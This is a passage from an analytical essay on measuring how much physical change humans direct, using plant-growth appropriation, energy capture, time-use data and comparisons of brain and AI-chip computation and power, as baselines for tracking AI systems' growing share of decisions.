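The published table gives 20% for built-up land, but calculating it from the table's figures gives 83%. The zero for growth lost in forestry is not a measurement, because Matej and colleagues assume that managed forests grow as fast as natural ones.

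The negative figure for cropland means that the world's fields now grow about 10% more than natural vegetation would there. Most of the extra growth comes from Asia, where farmers harvest 3.0 Gt of carbon from land that would naturally produce only 2.8 Gt. They harvest about 2.4 times as much per square kilometre as African farmers, but appropriate 63% of their cropland's potential NPP, compared with 72% in Africa.

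The 19% for 2020 can't be compared directly with Krausmann's 25% for 2005, so the two figures don't show that HANPP fell. Krausmann and colleagues included plants burned in fires that people started, while the newer harvest figures cover only crops, grazing, wood and the upkeep of green spaces in built-up areas. The studies also differ on how much plant growth remains on cropland after harvest, which is about 10% of potential NPP in the older one and about 32% in the newer one. Applied to all cropland, that difference comes to between 1.6 and 1.9 Gt, or more than half of the gap between the two totals. Nobody weighs this leftover growth, which includes weeds and stalks, so better harvest statistics alone would not settle which study is more accurate.

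HANPP has also become a warning indicator. The planetary boundaries framework sets limits on human pressure, beyond which the Earth system may become less stable, and one of these limits concerns the health of the living world. Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues (*Breaching planetary boundaries*, 2025) used a vegetation model to map HANPP for every year since 1600, along with a measure of how far vegetation and flows of water, carbon and nitrogen have departed from their natural state. They found that 60% of the world's land has passed its local boundary and 38% is at high risk. The figures for 1900 were 37% and 14%, according to a release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK, *60 percent of the world's land area is in a precarious state*, 2025).

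These percentages are shares of land area, so they depend on the thresholds the researchers choose. PIK's *Biointegrity data viewer* gives the HANPP thresholds as 5% for leaving the safe zone and 23% for entering the high-risk zone, so land where people take 5% of the plant growth can count as having passed the boundary. *Mapping functional biosphere integrity via human appropriated NPP and ecosystem change* (Stenzel, Priesner and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing the thresholds by comparison with ten other indicators of ecosystem health. That gives the thresholds some support, but it does not identify a level at which the whole planet would be in danger. The 2025 study leaves finding that level to future research.

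### Measuring area instead

A simpler approach is to count the land that people use. According to figures from Matej and colleagues, people use 84 million square kilometres, or 64% of the land in their maps, but appropriate only 19% of its potential plant growth. Most of the land used is pasture, where people may choose little except how many animals to graze. Totals for farmland also vary, because researchers disagree about how much open woodland and scrub counts as pasture.

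Other maps score how heavily people have altered each place. The human footprint index runs from 0 to 50 and combines infrastructure, population density and farming. *Global extent and change in human modification of terrestrial ecosystems* (2025) maps 16 kinds of industrial pressure, including farming, infrastructure and energy, from 1990 to 2022. These maps can show a mine or power station that barely affects HANPP. But a combined score has no physical unit, so it can't be compared with tonnes or watts, and it depends on how heavily roads are weighted relative to fields.

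The point at which AI systems overtake people would depend heavily on whether we measure area or plant growth. If software chose what to plant on every field in the world and people made all other decisions about land, the software would direct 19% of the land in use, 50% of HANPP and 66% of the harvest. AI systems would then be ahead of people by harvest but far behind by area.

### When more control lowers the figure

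HANPP has two advantages over the mass of objects or moved earth. Researchers have reconstructed it over several centuries, and it has a natural ceiling, because people cannot go on harvesting more than grows. That ceiling gives some idea of how much is left to take. HANPP is now 19% of potential NPP, so it could rise to at most a little over five times its present level unless farmers first made the land grow more.

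HANPP can fall either because farmers gain control over what their land produces or because they produce less. In Austria it fell from about 60% to 50% of above-ground growth between 1830 and 1995, although the population doubled and the harvest rose by about 70%. Haberl and colleagues explain that higher yields let farmers give up poorer land, where forest returned. In the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, HANPP fell from 22% to 16% after 1990 because the farming system had collapsed and farms were producing less.

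It can also stay level while farming changes greatly. In the United Kingdom, HANPP varied between 60% and 70% of above-ground growth from 1800 to 2000 with no clear trend, while the harvest doubled. Imports helped keep it level, because a growing share of the plants that fed British people grew abroad. Researchers can instead assign HANPP to the place where people consume the products, and *Product level dataset on embodied Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production 1990-2020* (2025) does so for trade between 222 countries. The HANPP from a hectare of soya then counts towards the country where people consume the soya, even though a farmer in another country chose to plant it.

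AI could have the same effect as better farming did in Austria. If software chose the seed, water and fertiliser for each part of a field and yields rose as a result, HANPP might fall even as the software took over more of the decisions. Krausmann and colleagues report that energy used in farming, including fertiliser production, had reached 13 exajoules (billion billion joules) a year by 2005, but HANPP counts only the effect of such inputs on plants, and subtracts any extra growth they produce.

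Much of HANPP is also not directed change. In 2000, harvest made up 60% of it and people used two-thirds of that harvest, so about 40% of HANPP was plant matter that somebody wanted. Most of the rest was by-products such as dead roots, unused straw and the slower growth of crops. The slower growth isn't directed, because a farmer would plant the same wheat even if the field grew as fast as the forest it replaced.

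Vitousek's middle definition is a better starting point for measuring direction, because it counts all growth on land where people choose the plants. In the 2020 data, 9.5 Gt of carbon grew on cropland, and people harvested another 3.4 Gt from pasture and forest. The total is 12.9 Gt, about 21% of the actual plant growth on land. This figure is rough, because it includes weeds and leaves out the growth of planted trees before anyone fells them. But it rises when a farmer irrigates a field, as a measure of direction should. Because the data cube maps each crop separately, researchers could combine it with records of which farms let software choose what to grow.

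Even with such adjustments, plant growth would be a poor measure of activity that needs no plants. Built-up land accounts for only about 6% of HANPP, although most of the world's trillion tonnes of human-made objects stand on it. HANPP also leaves out the sea. Haberl and colleagues cite estimates that feeding the fish people catch takes 8% to more than 10% of the ocean's plant growth. People manage most farmland, but most of the fish they catch come from stocks that nobody manages.

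Most AI infrastructure adds little to this measure. Matej and colleagues assume that building on land appropriates five-sixths of its potential NPP. A data centre covering a square kilometre of average cropland would therefore account for about 460 tonnes of carbon a year, only about 80 tonnes more than if farmers kept growing crops there. The increase would be the same whether the computers were idle or planning mines around the world. On bare desert, the data centre would add almost nothing.

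## Measuring the energy humans capture

Energy capture is all the energy a society obtains per person, including food, fuel and electricity. Unlike plant growth, it covers factories and data centres as well as farms. It measures all of these in a single unit, and historians have estimated it back to the last Ice Age.

### From White to Morris

The American anthropologist Leslie White proposed energy as a yardstick for human societies in 1943. White argued that a culture develops as people harness more energy per head each year, or as their tools put that energy to work more efficiently. White later wrote this as

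*C* = *E* × *T*,

where *C* is the level of cultural development, *E* is the energy each person harnesses in a year and *T* is the efficiency of the tools. Doubling either *E* or *T* doubles *C*. Most later work has measured only *E*, because evidence about the efficiency of past tools is even scarcer than evidence about past fuel.

Earl Cook, a geoscientist, published the first long series of estimates in *Scientific American* in 1971. The table gives them in thousands of kilocalories (kcal) per person per day.

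| Society | Food and feed | Homes and shops | Industry and farming | Transport | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest humans | 2 | – | – | – | 2 |
| Hunters | 3 | 2 | – | – | 5 |
| Early farmers, 5000 BCE | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | 12 |
| North-west Europe, 1400 | 6 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 26 |
| England, 1875 | 7 | 32 | 24 | 14 | 77 |
| United States, 1970 | 10 | 66 | 91 | 63 | 230 |

Food and feed rose only fivefold, mostly because people ate more meat, which required more animal feed. Nearly all the growth in energy capture came from energy used for other purposes.

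Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford University, rebuilt the series in *The Measure of Civilization* (2013). Energy capture is one of four parts of Morris's index of social development, along with the size of the largest city, information technology and the capacity to wage war. The highest value in the year 2000 earns 250 points on each part, so the energy score is

250 × (kcal per person per day) ÷ 230,000.

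Morris counts food, whether people eat it or feed it to animals; fuel for cooking, heating, kilns and machines, including wind and water power; and the energy in raw materials for buildings, tools and clothes. In a made-up farming society, for example, each person eats 2,500 kcal a day, 250 of them as meat. If an animal eats ten calories of feed for each calorie of meat it provides, the food comes to 2,250 + 2,500 = 4,750 kcal. An ox that eats 24,000 kcal a day and ploughs for eight people adds 3,000 kcal per person. Dry wood holds about 4,000 kcal per kilogram, so burning two kilograms a day in the household fire adds 8,000 kcal, and another kilogram and a half for kilns, baths and smelting adds 6,000. The total is about 22,000 kcal per person per day.

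Archaeologists know fairly well how much people ate, because a body can't live on much less than 2,000 kcal a day or use much more than twice that. How much firewood people burned is harder to estimate, and one more kilogram per person a day adds as much energy as Morris thinks an Ice Age forager captured in total.

The next table gives some of Morris's values, rounded to the nearest thousand. Each is for the most developed region, or "core", of the West or the East at the time. The Western core moved from the Middle East to the Mediterranean, then to north-western Europe and then to the United States. The Eastern core was in China for most of history and in Japan by the twentieth century.

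| Date | Western core (kcal per person per day) | Eastern core |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 CE | 31,000 | 27,000 |
| 1000 CE | 26,000 | 30,000 |
| 1800 | 38,000 | 36,000 |
| 1900 | 92,000 | 49,000 |
| 2000 | 230,000 | 104,000 |

*Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (Morris 2022) identifies two long falls that interrupted the rise in energy capture, from 1200 to 1000 BCE and from 100 to 600 CE. It finds that no society reached the Roman level again until China did under the Song dynasty, around 1100 CE.

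### What historians dispute

Morris calls it infuriating that Cook gave no sources, but he reports reaching similar numbers after gathering evidence from archaeology, ancient texts and studies of living societies. Their agreement is only weak support for the numbers, because Morris set out to improve on Cook's figures and so already knew them.

Several economists deny that there was much growth before 1800. Robert Lucas put incomes in all earlier societies at the equivalent of $400 to $800 a year, and Gregory Clark wrote that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person 100,000 years earlier. Morris replies that they have misread Thomas Malthus, whose theory of population they rely on. Malthus thought that population growth would hold down the supply of food per person, but not the supply of manufactured goods. Skeletons suggest that people in 1500 CE ate no better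 than people in 4000 BCE, but excavated houses suggest to Morris that people's material goods had roughly tripled.

On a chart that ends in 1500, energy capture climbs visibly over the previous 5,000 years. If the same chart continues to 2000, the modern rise is so steep that everything before it looks flat.

In *Energy Consumption in the Roman World*, Malanima (2013) argues that energy use per head was the same in all farming societies from the fifth millennium BCE to the nineteenth century. Morris estimates that it tripled in the West between 4000 BCE and the height of Rome. Part of the gap arises because Malanima counts food, firewood and fodder for working animals, whereas Morris also counts raw materials and follows the richest region. The rest probably comes from different estimates of how much wood people burned, which hardly anyone recorded.

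Other scholars reject the whole exercise. The ancient historian Moses Finley dismissed attempts to measure Greek and Roman growth as a schoolboy's version of Adam Smith, and David Graeber and David Wengrow called measuring ancient incomes "a bit silly". Morris accepts that individual figures will always be disputable but thinks the overall pattern is clear. He seems right about the largest changes. The West's lead in 1 CE would disappear if its figure were 10% too high and the East's 10% too low, but no plausible error could account for the sixfold rise since 1800.

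According to Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the classicist Richard Seaford objected that Morris's theory in a later book assumed that competition and the pursuit of efficiency drive all cultural change, and so presented the ideology of late capitalism as a fact of nature. Morris dismissed the charge. The objection matters here because people who capture more energy under competitive pressure may not have chosen the result, which Haff also argued about the technosphere.

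Morris treats intentions as fundamental to cultural evolution. But because nobody can observe what people in the past were thinking, Morris assumes that the ideas that succeed are those that most people think best in their circumstances. A measure of how much change humans direct would need evidence for that assumption.

### The world total today

Morris's figures describe the richest regions. For the whole world, the usual round number of 20 TW, shared among eight billion people, gives

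20 × 10¹² W ÷ (8 × 10⁹) = 2,500 W each.

Over a day of 86,400 seconds, with 4,184 joules to the kilocalorie, this comes to

2,500 × 86,400 ÷ 4,184 ≈ 52,000 kcal.

That is about 26 times what a person needs to eat and less than a quarter of Morris's figure for the United States in 2000.

The latest measured total is slightly lower. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts world energy supply in 2025 at 600.31 exajoules (EJ), up 1.7% from 2024. This is an average of 19.0 TW, or 2.3 kW per person (about 48,000 kcal a day).

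Much of the difference between 19 and 20 TW may come from how primary energy is counted. Coal holds a definite amount of heat, but there is no equally obvious way to count the primary energy behind a solar panel's electricity. Since 2025 the Energy Institute has counted solar, wind and hydroelectric power as the electricity they produce. It counts nuclear power as the reactor's heat, which it assumes is about three times the electricity produced, and geothermal power as ten times the electricity produced. Solar and nuclear power each supplied almost 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, but nuclear power adds 31 EJ to the total and solar about 10 EJ. The geothermal rule is part of the reason that Iceland, which makes much of its electricity from underground heat, has the highest energy supply per person of any country listed.

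Until 2025 the Energy Institute instead counted the fuel a power station would have burned to produce the same electricity. If the station turns 40% of the fuel's heat into electricity, the 36 EJ from solar, wind and hydroelectric power would count as 90 EJ, and the world total would be about 654 EJ, or 20.7 TW. Under the present convention, a country that replaces a coal-fired power station with solar panels appears to use about 60% less energy for the same electricity.

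The Energy Institute also counts only commercially traded fuels and modern renewable electricity. Its figure for eastern Africa, 4.47 gigajoules per person per year, equals about 2,900 kcal per person per day, which is less than Morris estimates for an Ice Age forager. People there use at least as much energy as foragers did, but the figure leaves out the food they eat and the wood they gather and burn.

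Adding plants also raises the world total substantially. Matej and colleagues estimate that the 2020 harvest contained 10.3 Gt of carbon, which holds roughly 380 EJ at 37 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. That is another 12 TW, which would bring human energy capture to about 31 TW. This is an upper figure because the harvest estimate includes unused straw and roots.

Even by the narrower count, most human energy use has occurred since 1950. Syvitski and colleagues estimated in 2020 that people had used about 22 zettajoules (22,000 EJ) since then, compared with 14.6 zettajoules in the rest of the Holocene, which began 11,700 years ago, after the last Ice Age. The average rate since 1950 was therefore about 250 times the earlier one.

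The newer statistics allow a rough check. The Energy Institute reports that demand has grown sixfold in 75 years, so it must have been about 100 EJ a year at the start. If demand grew steadily at that pace, it totaled about 18 zettajoules between 1950 and 2020. Gathered firewood could account for much of the remaining four zettajoules.

### Comparing human energy with natural flows

Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 173,000 TW. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30% of it, and the planet absorbs the remaining 121,000 TW. The Earth absorbs as much energy in about 80 minutes as people get from all commercial sources in a year.

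The comparison makes people look negligible, but most absorbed sunlight only warms the land, sea and air. Axel Kleidon, an Earth system scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry, compares people instead with the planet's free energy, meaning energy able to do work, such as pushing air or building sugar. An engine that runs on heat can turn at most

1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

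of the heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. The Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvin, and the planet radiates to space as if it were at 255 kelvin, so the limit is about 11%. The atmosphere gets nowhere near it, because winds carry heat from warm places to cold ones and so weaken the temperature difference that drives them. Kleidon estimates that the atmosphere generates about 900 TW of motion, less than 1% of the sunlight absorbed.

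The table compares several flows with the 19 TW of commercial energy.

| Flow | Size (TW) | Human use by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 121,000 | 0.02% |
| Generation of winds | 900 | 2% |
| Heat building up through global warming | 500 | 4% |
| Photosynthesis, land and sea | 215 | 9% |
| Growth of land plants, with roots | 71 | 27% |
| Heat from the Earth's interior | 47 | 40% |
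| Growth of land plants above ground | 40 | 48% |
| Tides | 4 | 5 times as large |

The figure for photosynthesis also comes from Kleidon and includes the energy plants use in respiration. The 40 TW for growth above ground is twice the 20 TW of human energy use, as in the comparison by Galbraith and colleagues. Data from Matej and colleagues give a similar figure for growth above ground. They put the actual growth of land plants at 61 Gt of carbon a year, equivalent to 71 TW, and somewhat more than half of plant growth is usually above ground.

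The largest human effect on the planet's energy flows is global warming, a by-product of activities such as burning coal. It adds heat to the Earth at about one watt per square metre, or some 500 TW, which is more than 25 times the rate at which people use energy. The carbon dioxide from burning a tonne of coal goes on trapping heat for centuries after the furnace has cooled.

Kleidon also distinguishes two ways of getting more energy. Wind farms and crops draw on free energy that the atmosphere and plants have already generated, so when humans take more, less remains for other processes. Solar panels add to the planet's supply of free energy by converting sunlight before it becomes low-temperature heat. A solar farm in a desert could therefore increase human energy use without taking anything from plants.

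Another measure is "energy rate density", the energy that flows through each gram of a thing every second, which the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson uses to measure complexity. In ergs per second per gram, Morris gives barely 10 for stars and planets, 900 for simple algae, 40,000 for the earliest human societies and two million for modern technological economies. But the human figures divide all of a society's energy by the mass of its people alone. Twenty terawatts divided by 0.4 Gt of human bodies gives 500,000. If we also count the trillion tonnes of objects through which most of the energy flows, the result drops to 200, below the figure for algae.

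### The Kardashev scale

In 1964, while considering how to detect signals from other civilisations, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed a scale ranking civilisations by their energy use. A Type I civilisation uses about as much energy as humanity did then, which Kardashev put at 4 TW. Type II uses the whole output of its star, and Type III the output of its galaxy.

Carl Sagan later redefined the types as round powers of ten and added a formula for the values between them:

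*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) ÷ 10,

where *P* is power in watts. Type I becomes 10¹⁶ watts, Type II 10²⁶ and Type III 10³⁶. For 19 TW, the logarithm is 13.28, so

*K* = (13.28 − 6) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.73.

Humanity had therefore already reached Type I under Kardashev's definition but is still short of it under Sagan's. Meeting Sagan's definition would require about 525 times humanity's present power. That would take some 450 years at the past decade's growth of 1.4% a year, or 260 years at the average rate since 1950.

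Using energy at Sagan's Type I level would also heat the Earth enough to make it hard to live on. Spread over the Earth's surface, 10¹⁶ watts is almost 20 watts per square metre, several times the warming effect of all the greenhouse gases people have added so far. People could avoid most of that extra heat only by using sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway.

The scale suits astronomers, who may not know a distant civilisation's power to within a factor of a thousand, but it is of little use for tracking changes on Earth. Sixfold growth in energy use since 1950 raised *K* only from 0.65 to 0.73, and switching between the two accounting conventions changes it by 0.004. If AI systems went from directing none of the world's energy use to directing half, and the total stayed the same, *K* would not change.

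### Energy as a guide to direction

Suppliers meter most commercial energy because customers pay for it, so the totals are more reliable than those for moved earth and appear sooner than those for plant growth. The Energy Institute published its 2025 figures in 2026. Energy figures, like those for moved earth, show sudden changes. World energy supply fell by 4.3% in 2020, during the pandemic, and rose by 5.1% the next year.

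Energy also limits how much physical change is possible, though for some kinds of change the limit is very loose. Lifting the 316 Gt of rock and soil that people move in a year by 100 metres would take

316 × 10¹² kg × 9.8 m/s² × 100 m ≈ 0.3 EJ,

or about 0.05% of the world's supply. Real mines use far more than this minimum, because engines waste fuel, trucks have to carry their own weight, and mills crush the ore. For cement the limit is much tighter. The chemical reactions that turn limestone and clay into clinker, its main ingredient, need about 1.8 gigajoules per tonne, and typical kilns use roughly twice that. However good the software that runs a kiln, it could at most double the clinker from the same heat.

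In between, efficiency can change a great deal. By the Energy Institute's figures, the world economy has grown 14-fold in 75 years while energy use has grown sixfold, so each joule now supports about 2.3 times as much output. A count of joules omits this efficiency, which is White's *T*. Better control can therefore lower the measure, as it can with plant growth. If software takes over routing a mine's trucks and cuts their diesel use by a tenth, it directs more of the mine's work than before, but less energy than the drivers did when they chose the routes.

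The counterfactual test shows that much energy use is not directed either. A driver burns petrol to move a car, and would stop if it no longer did so. The heat from the radiator and exhaust is a by-product that the driver usually doesn't want. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* reports that fossil fuels make up 86% of primary energy and lose roughly two-thirds of their energy in combustion. That is about 345 EJ a year of mostly unwanted heat. The remaining 255 EJ a year, or 8 TW, is a better starting point for measuring directed energy, but it is still too high because nuclear power stations also waste heat.

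This narrower measure, often called useful energy, also changes little when people switch to more efficient machines that do the same work. An electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol car, according to the Energy Institute's review. If every driver changed to an electric car, the primary total would fall sharply while the useful energy that moved the cars stayed nearly the same. Nobody meters useful energy, so researchers have to estimate it from the efficiency of engines, boilers and lamps. The result is less precise than the primary total, but useful energy is the better quantity to measure.

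Neither version records who or what chose how the energy was used. An electricity meter records the customer, the amount and often the time, but it gives the same reading whether the owner sets the heating or a program does. Several choices can also affect the use of a single joule. A homeowner picks a temperature, a thermostat controls when the heat pump runs, and a grid operator's software selects the power stations that supply it. An attribution rule would have to state which of these choices counts.

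The energy used in making a decision does not indicate how much energy the decision directs. A planner's laptop may draw 50 watts while the mine it helps to plan draws 50 megawatts, a million times as much. Likewise, the electricity used by AI data centres is part of the AI footprint, but it does not indicate how much energy AI decisions direct.

Control records could fill part of the gap. Many thermostats, industrial furnaces and car chargers already log each change of setting, and some record whether the command came from a person or was automatic. Matching these logs to meter readings would show how much energy use followed each kind of command. This should become easier as more energy use becomes electric. Demand for electricity rose by 3% in 2025, faster than total energy supply. Gathered firewood would remain the hardest to measure this way because it has no meter or control log, though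 for now it is safe to assume that people choose nearly all of its use.

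## Measuring the time and computation spent on decisions

Tonnes, plant growth and joules measure physical change. Another approach is to measure the capacity to make decisions. People have a fixed number of hours in which to decide things and carry them out, and brains and computers can perform a limited number of operations per second. Neither limit depends on how much rock a decision moves.

### How humanity spends its hours

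Eight billion people have about 190 billion hours a day in total. *The global human day* (Fajzel, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) estimates how people spend that time. The researchers combined time-use surveys from 58 countries, most based on diaries that people fill in every few minutes, with employment statistics from 139. Together the data cover 145 countries between 2000 and 2019. Many surveys leave out children, so the researchers modelled the time of people under 18 from figures on schooling, child labour and sleep. They filled the remaining gaps with regional averages.

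The sources describe activities in incompatible ways, so Fajzel and colleagues sorted the activities into 24 types by the outcome that motivates them. Cooking counts as preparing food whether at home or in a restaurant, and a bus driver and the passengers both count under moving people. At least three coders judged each activity separately, and they could split an activity between several types. The table gives the results in four broad groups.

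| Purpose | Hours per person per day | World total (billion hours a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep and bed rest | 9.1 | 73 |
| Changing people's own bodies, minds and experiences | 9.4 | 75 |
| Changing the world outside people | 3.4 | 27 |
| Organising, including transport, trade, law and government | 2.1 | 17 |

The hours spent on the world outside people are the closest to a baseline for directed change:

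3.4 hours × 8 billion people ≈ 27 billion hours a day.

These hours cover farming, cooking, mining, building, manufacturing and cleaning, and make up 14% of all human time, or a little under a quarter of waking time. The hours spent on organising could arguably be added, because freight moves material and governments decide where roads go. That would raise the total to 44 billion hours, but it would also include commuting and shopping.

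This is the only baseline whose total is based directly on what people intended. A count of hours starts from the purpose, so it leaves out most by-products. The other baselines start from a result, such as a tonne of moved rock, and need the counterfactual test afterwards to remove the by-products. Even Galbraith and colleagues, who sorted the technosphere by intended use, took its total mass from statistics on materials.

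The intentions are still partly guesswork, because the coders inferred them from the names of activities. Someone who works in a cement plant may only want the wages. Fajzel and colleagues follow the usual practice in economics and classify work in a firm by the firm's final product, so an hour of a mine planner's work and an hour of work by a truck driver who follows a program's instructions count equally as extracting materials. The measure covers human effort towards a physical result, but does not separate choosing the result from carrying it out.

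### How much change an hour produces

Extracting all the world's raw materials takes about four minutes per person a day, and providing all its energy takes about two. Together these come to 285 billion hours a year. Cooper and colleagues estimate that mining and quarrying moved about 165 Gt in 2015, or roughly 0.6 tonnes for each of those hours. Miners must move more than this per hour, because the total also includes time spent logging, gathering firewood and running power stations. People spend about 40 minutes a day cleaning and tidying the places they live in, nearly seven times as long as they spend on materials and energy, but this moves very little mass.

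Fajzel and colleagues make a similar comparison for energy. An adult of 70 kilograms doing typical work burns about 190 watts. If everyone did this for two minutes a day, the average over the day and the whole population would be

190 W × (2 ÷ 1,440) × 8 billion ≈ 2 GW.

People who provide energy use about 2 GW of bodily energy to deliver about 13 TW to users, more than 5,000 times as much.

The ratio of hours to physical change also depends heavily on machinery. Averaged over the whole population, people in the poorest countries spend more than an hour a day growing and collecting food, while people in the richest spend less than five minutes. The difference of about 1.2 hours is more than a third of the 3.4-hour world average. Fajzel and colleagues attribute most of this difference to labour-saving technology, such as tractors, which replaces labour but not the choice of what to plant.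 A farmer with a large tractor directs change on far more land per hour than a farmer with a hoe. If hours of farm work fell again, data on hours alone could not show whether the cause was better tractors or software that had started choosing the crops.

Some activities don't take less time as countries get richer. Food preparation and travel each stay at about 0.9 hours, and people in rich countries spend slightly more time on infrastructure. A fall in the time spent on one of these activities might therefore be better evidence of something new than a fall in farm work.

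The data end in 2019, before language models came into wide use, which makes them a good early baseline. Time-use data will be slow to show any change, because most countries that collect them do so no more than once a decade. Fajzel and colleagues suggest that later work could also record what technology people use during each activity. A diary with a column for AI could show how many of the 27 billion hours people spend working with it, but it would miss work that no longer takes a person any time.

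### Comparing brains with AI chips

Hours cannot measure how much decision-making AI systems do, because one data centre can run thousands of copies of a program at once. Computation can serve as a common measure for humans and AI. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication, and give a computer's speed in FLOP per second.

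Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. The estimate that Carlsmith finds most plausible comes from the brain's mechanisms. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each signal, the range is

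10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP per second

to

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Carlsmith also considered physical limits. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A third method is to scale up from parts of the nervous system that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, but Carlsmith gave it less weight because those parts may not be typical. Overall, Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. Coefficient Giving, which published the study under its former name, Open Philanthropy, now warns that some of the content may be outdated, but has not changed these figures.

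For AI, Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, gives the capacity of the chips that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Cottier works at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, and expresses the total as 20.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so together they could perform

20.2 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²² FLOP per second.

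The table multiplies Carlsmith's figures by 8.2 billion people and compares the results with that capacity.

| FLOP per second for one brain | All brains | Multiple of AI capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of the plausible range) | 8 × 10²² | 2 |
| 10¹⁵ (probably enough) | 8 × 10²⁴ | 200 |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of the plausible range) | 8 × 10²⁶ | 20,000 |
| 10²¹ (less than a 10% chance of needing more) | 8 × 10³⁰ | 200 million |

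The brain estimates are the main source of uncertainty, but AI capacity is growing fast enough to limit their effect on the date when it passes the brain total. According to Epoch AI, total AI capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, AI chips would have passed the lowest brain total during 2026, and each tenfold increase in the brain estimate would delay the crossing by only about two years. Growth may be slowing, though. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in total capacity should eventually slow to match, and each tenfold increase would then add two and a half years.

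The comparison also overstates the chips' computation, because 4 × 10²² is a peak rate. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared a model of Nvidia's chips with 111 test runs of a language model. In the best fit, the chips reached about 65% of their rated speed for calculating and about 30% of their rated speed for moving data. For the brain, Carlsmith's figures are amounts of computing power that would be enough to match it. A more efficient program might need much less, so Carlsmith declines to call any of these figures the brain's "equivalent".

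### Comparing their power

Power avoids most of the uncertainty about how brains compute. A brain uses about 20 watts, so all of them together use

8.2 billion × 20 W = 164 GW.

That is under 1% of humanity's energy use. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, which is only part of AI's footprint. Actual use would be lower, because the estimate assumes that every chip runs at its maximum rated power. It then multiplies the total by 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) puts AI's power use in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand, and reports that the power data centres require has roughly doubled every year.

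Brains therefore use between five and six times as much power as the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. This comparison is uneven because the 30 GW includes the equipment that supports the chips, but the 164 GW excludes the bodies that support the brains. A person who eats 2,000 kcal a day uses about 100 watts, so the whole population uses roughly 800 GW, or 27 times as much as the chips and their supporting equipment. The chips alone use 12 GW, so brains alone use about 14 times as much power as the chips.

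The comparison between people and AI also looks very different in power than in computation. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, people use 200 times as much computation as AI but less than six times as much power, which would make brains almost 40 times as efficient as data centres. If the figure is closer to 10¹³, data centres are already more than twice as efficient as brains. Since chips keep improving, AI's computing capacity grows faster than its power use, and the two measures would give different crossover dates even if everyone agreed on the brain's FLOP figure.

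### Computation in living cells

Cells process information too, whenever they copy their DNA. The astronomer Greg Laughlin estimated the rate in 2014 and returned to it in a blog post, *the singularity* (2025). The calculation assumes that life produces 10¹⁸ grams of new wet mass a year, that a cell weighs a billionth of a gram, and that each new cell has to copy about a billion base pairs, the units of the DNA code. It counts ten bit operations, which are steps on single binary digits, for each base pair:

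10¹⁸ g ÷ 10⁻⁹ g = 10²⁷ cells a year

10²⁷ × 10⁹ × 10 = 10³⁷ bit operations a year

10³⁷ ÷ (3.2 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 3 × 10²⁹ bit operations a second.

Laughlin assumes a billion base pairs per cell, while a bacterium typically has a few million. But a bacterium also weighs only about a thousandth as much as the cell in the calculation, so a gram of bacteria contains at least as much DNA as Laughlin assumes. Large plant cells full of water would lower the estimate because they contain less DNA per gram.

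Laughlin then estimated that all the world's artificial computing in mid-2025, including phones, was equivalent to 30 million H100 chips. At 100 bit operations per FLOP, that is 6 × 10²⁴ bit operations a second, or a fifty-thousandth of the rate for living cells. *the singularity* relates this gap to satellite images, where forests are still much easier to find than data centres.

In *Information in the Biosphere* (2016), Michael Gillings, Martin Hilbert and Darrell Kemp instead compared the information stored in DNA with the information stored digitally. All the DNA on Earth has about 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs. Each holds two bits because it can take one of four forms, so the total is about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes. Digital storage held about 5 × 10²¹ bytes in 2014. They calculated that it would match DNA in about 110 years if it kept growing at the current rate, which they put at 30% to 38% a year.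 At 38% it would take about 110 years, and at 30% about 135.

Both comparisons are between copies, and copying something does not involve choosing it. A trillion bacteria with the same genome hold hardly more information than one, just as a trillion copies of a film hold hardly more than one copy. If we convert the brain total of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second at Laughlin's rate of 100 bit operations per FLOP, DNA copying exceeds all human thought by a factor of more than 300. Yet under the definitions used here, the growth of an unmanaged forest is natural change that no agent directs. These figures therefore cannot serve as a baseline for direction, though they may help show how large digital technology has become compared with life.

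### Why operations are not decisions

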